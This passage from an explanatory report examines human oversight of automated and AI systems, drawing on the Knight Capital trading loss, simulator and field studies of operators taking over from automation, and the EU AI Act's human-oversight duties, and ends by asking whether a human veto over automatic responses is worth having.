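Knight had also missed a chance to improve its rules between crises. In October 2011 one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss did the company much more harm and nearly bankrupted it, according to the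 Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### People who supervise automation

Knight's staff had to step into a process that normally ran without them. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this is difficult. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the cases they cannot automate, which are the hardest. Operators get little practice for these cases because the machine does everything else. They must also monitor a system that almost never fails, which people do poorly. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on its operators, even though they are less prepared to step in.

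Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the argument to the usual remedies, such as training and written procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, a longer procedure for a rare emergency gives the operator more to read at the worst moment.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues measured part of this effect in an experiment with 204 students (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). The students directed aircraft in a simulator. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30.

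Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly. The other group intervened more often when there was no conflict. An earlier meta-analysis, which Griffiths and colleagues summarise, found a similar trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over.

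The 12-second delay would hardly matter to an analyst facing an average intruder. In Spain, however, the frequency passed every load-shedding threshold in 1.9 seconds, so even the faster group would have been too late. The experiment probably understates the problem for real operators, because its software failed about once every 15 minutes, whereas a grid operator may wait years for a protection scheme to fail.

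The evidence on over-reliance was less clear. In a previous experiment by the same group, students took over more slowly when their trust in the software rose. This time, students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average. Workload had a clearer effect. For each point above their own average workload on a ten-point scale, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. This is a problem in emergencies, which give operators more to do just when they have to take over.

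### Studies with grid and security staff

Experienced operators may do better than students, but the studies that include them mostly test easier tasks. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, uses an AI tool called GridOptions. It suggests ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead, and operators make and carry out every decision. To discourage blind acceptance, the tool shows several options with evidence for and against each.

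Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored an average of 90 out of 100 for completing 11 small tasks, and their trust in such tools averaged 69. Three rated their workload as minimal, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done so well. The results show that operators can use the tool, but the researchers did not test whether they would catch its mistakes, because none of its recommendations in the test were poor.

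Other TenneT research suggests where operators' judgement is most useful. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators to think aloud in the control room during two sessions. Their decisions depended on two things that change in opposite directions: as the moment of action approaches, forecasts become more certain but there is less time. The researchers propose a different role for the operator at each stage:

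| Stage | What the operator would do with the AI |
|---|---|
| The day before | Explore several weather scenarios without committing to a plan |
| Later, within the day | Prepare a set of plans with different costs and risks |
| After an unexpected outage | Review plans already calculated, set limits for a quick new calculation, then choose one |

In their example, the new calculation may take up to five minutes, so even the fastest form of this teamwork is far too slow for load shedding. But it would suit deciding which protection schemes to arm.

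Training can address those decisions too. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator exercises at a US national laboratory with operators from four utilities. A trainer asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next. One question was how the arming levels of a special protection scheme would change during the day. Operators had trouble managing alarms, and rotating between workstations made this worse. The trainers suggested uniform terms and help files linked to each alarm. At Knight, staff might have been more likely to read e-mails clearly labelled as alarms.

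Security staff have more time per decision, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft that compared analysts who had an AI agent to help sort suspicious e-mails with analysts who did not. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They did not simply accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious". They also spent 53% more time on malicious e-mails, which may have left less time for messages that the agent had wrongly cleared. Microsoft sells the agent, so an outside trial would be welcome.

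People also have knowledge that the software lacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study at a large university's security centre, found that sorting alerts required local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring false alarms. Most of the analysts were students learning the job through this routine work. If an AI took over this work, they would lose the practice they need for harder cases, as Bainbridge predicted for factory operators.

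### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but the Act does not list financial markets among the high-risk uses.

The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Ordinary load-shedding relays, trading halts and automatic reclosing are therefore outside the Act, although fixed rules like these were involved in most of the mismatched responses described so far. Sector rules such as grid codes still apply to these systems.

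For systems that do use AI, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrows the high-risk category further. A safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. AI used solely for cybersecurity does not qualify. This rule seems to exclude most automatic containment, even though isolating the wrong machine in a plant could cause physical harm.

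The draft draws a less clear line for the grid. It classes AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check or warns a control room of a coming outage. The Commission reasons that the outage-warning system does not act by itself. An owner could therefore have an incentive to make a person approve every action, even if that person has no time to think, to argue that the AI only advises. The final guidelines should include a test of whether that person can realistically refuse.

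Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system so that it "come[s] to a halt in a safe state". Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Certain biometric identification systems are the only ones for which the article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

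A learned load-shedding controller could therefore probably comply without giving its operator a veto over each action. The operator could choose when to arm it, switch it off if it behaved oddly, and reconnect customers afterwards. The requirement for a safe state is harder to meet, because a grid that is losing frequency is not safe if its controller just stops. The obvious solution is for ordinary relays to take over whenever someone switches the controller off, as long as they do not depend on the same equipment as the controller.

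These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the substance of the duties has not otherwise changed.

### Is a human veto worth having?

Supporters of a veto argue that only a person can recognise a crisis that the designers did not foresee. People have handled such crises well. PJM's operators rebalanced the grid within nine minutes after the data centres disconnected in July 2026, and Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down a pipeline for which no automatic rule existed. In both cases people took action themselves, with at least several minutes to do it, and nobody vetoed a machine. These cases are strong evidence for keeping people trained and equipped to act, but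 much weaker evidence for making an automatic response wait for them.

Sceptics reply that a veto nobody can use in time provides someone to blame but no control. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one complaining that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The Spanish and Knight cases support them on control. Spain's operators had the authority to connect the idle reactors but not enough time to do it. Knight's staff had time to intervene, and the authority, but no clear information or plan.

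There is less evidence on blame. The SEC held Knight responsible as a company and did not penalise the technician who missed the eighth server. The AI Act could still lead to disputes, because it divides the work of countering automation bias unevenly between the company that provides a system and the one that uses it, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

The sceptics are right about responses that act within seconds, and people should put their effort into arming the system, releasing it and revising its rules. For slower responses, owners can test whether a veto works by planting wrong recommendations in drills and counting how many the operators stop in the time available. If operators miss all of 20 planted errors, the owner can be about 95% confident that the veto stops fewer than one in seven. Operators who know they are in a drill will probably be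 more alert than usual, so a veto that fails in a drill should not count as a safeguard.
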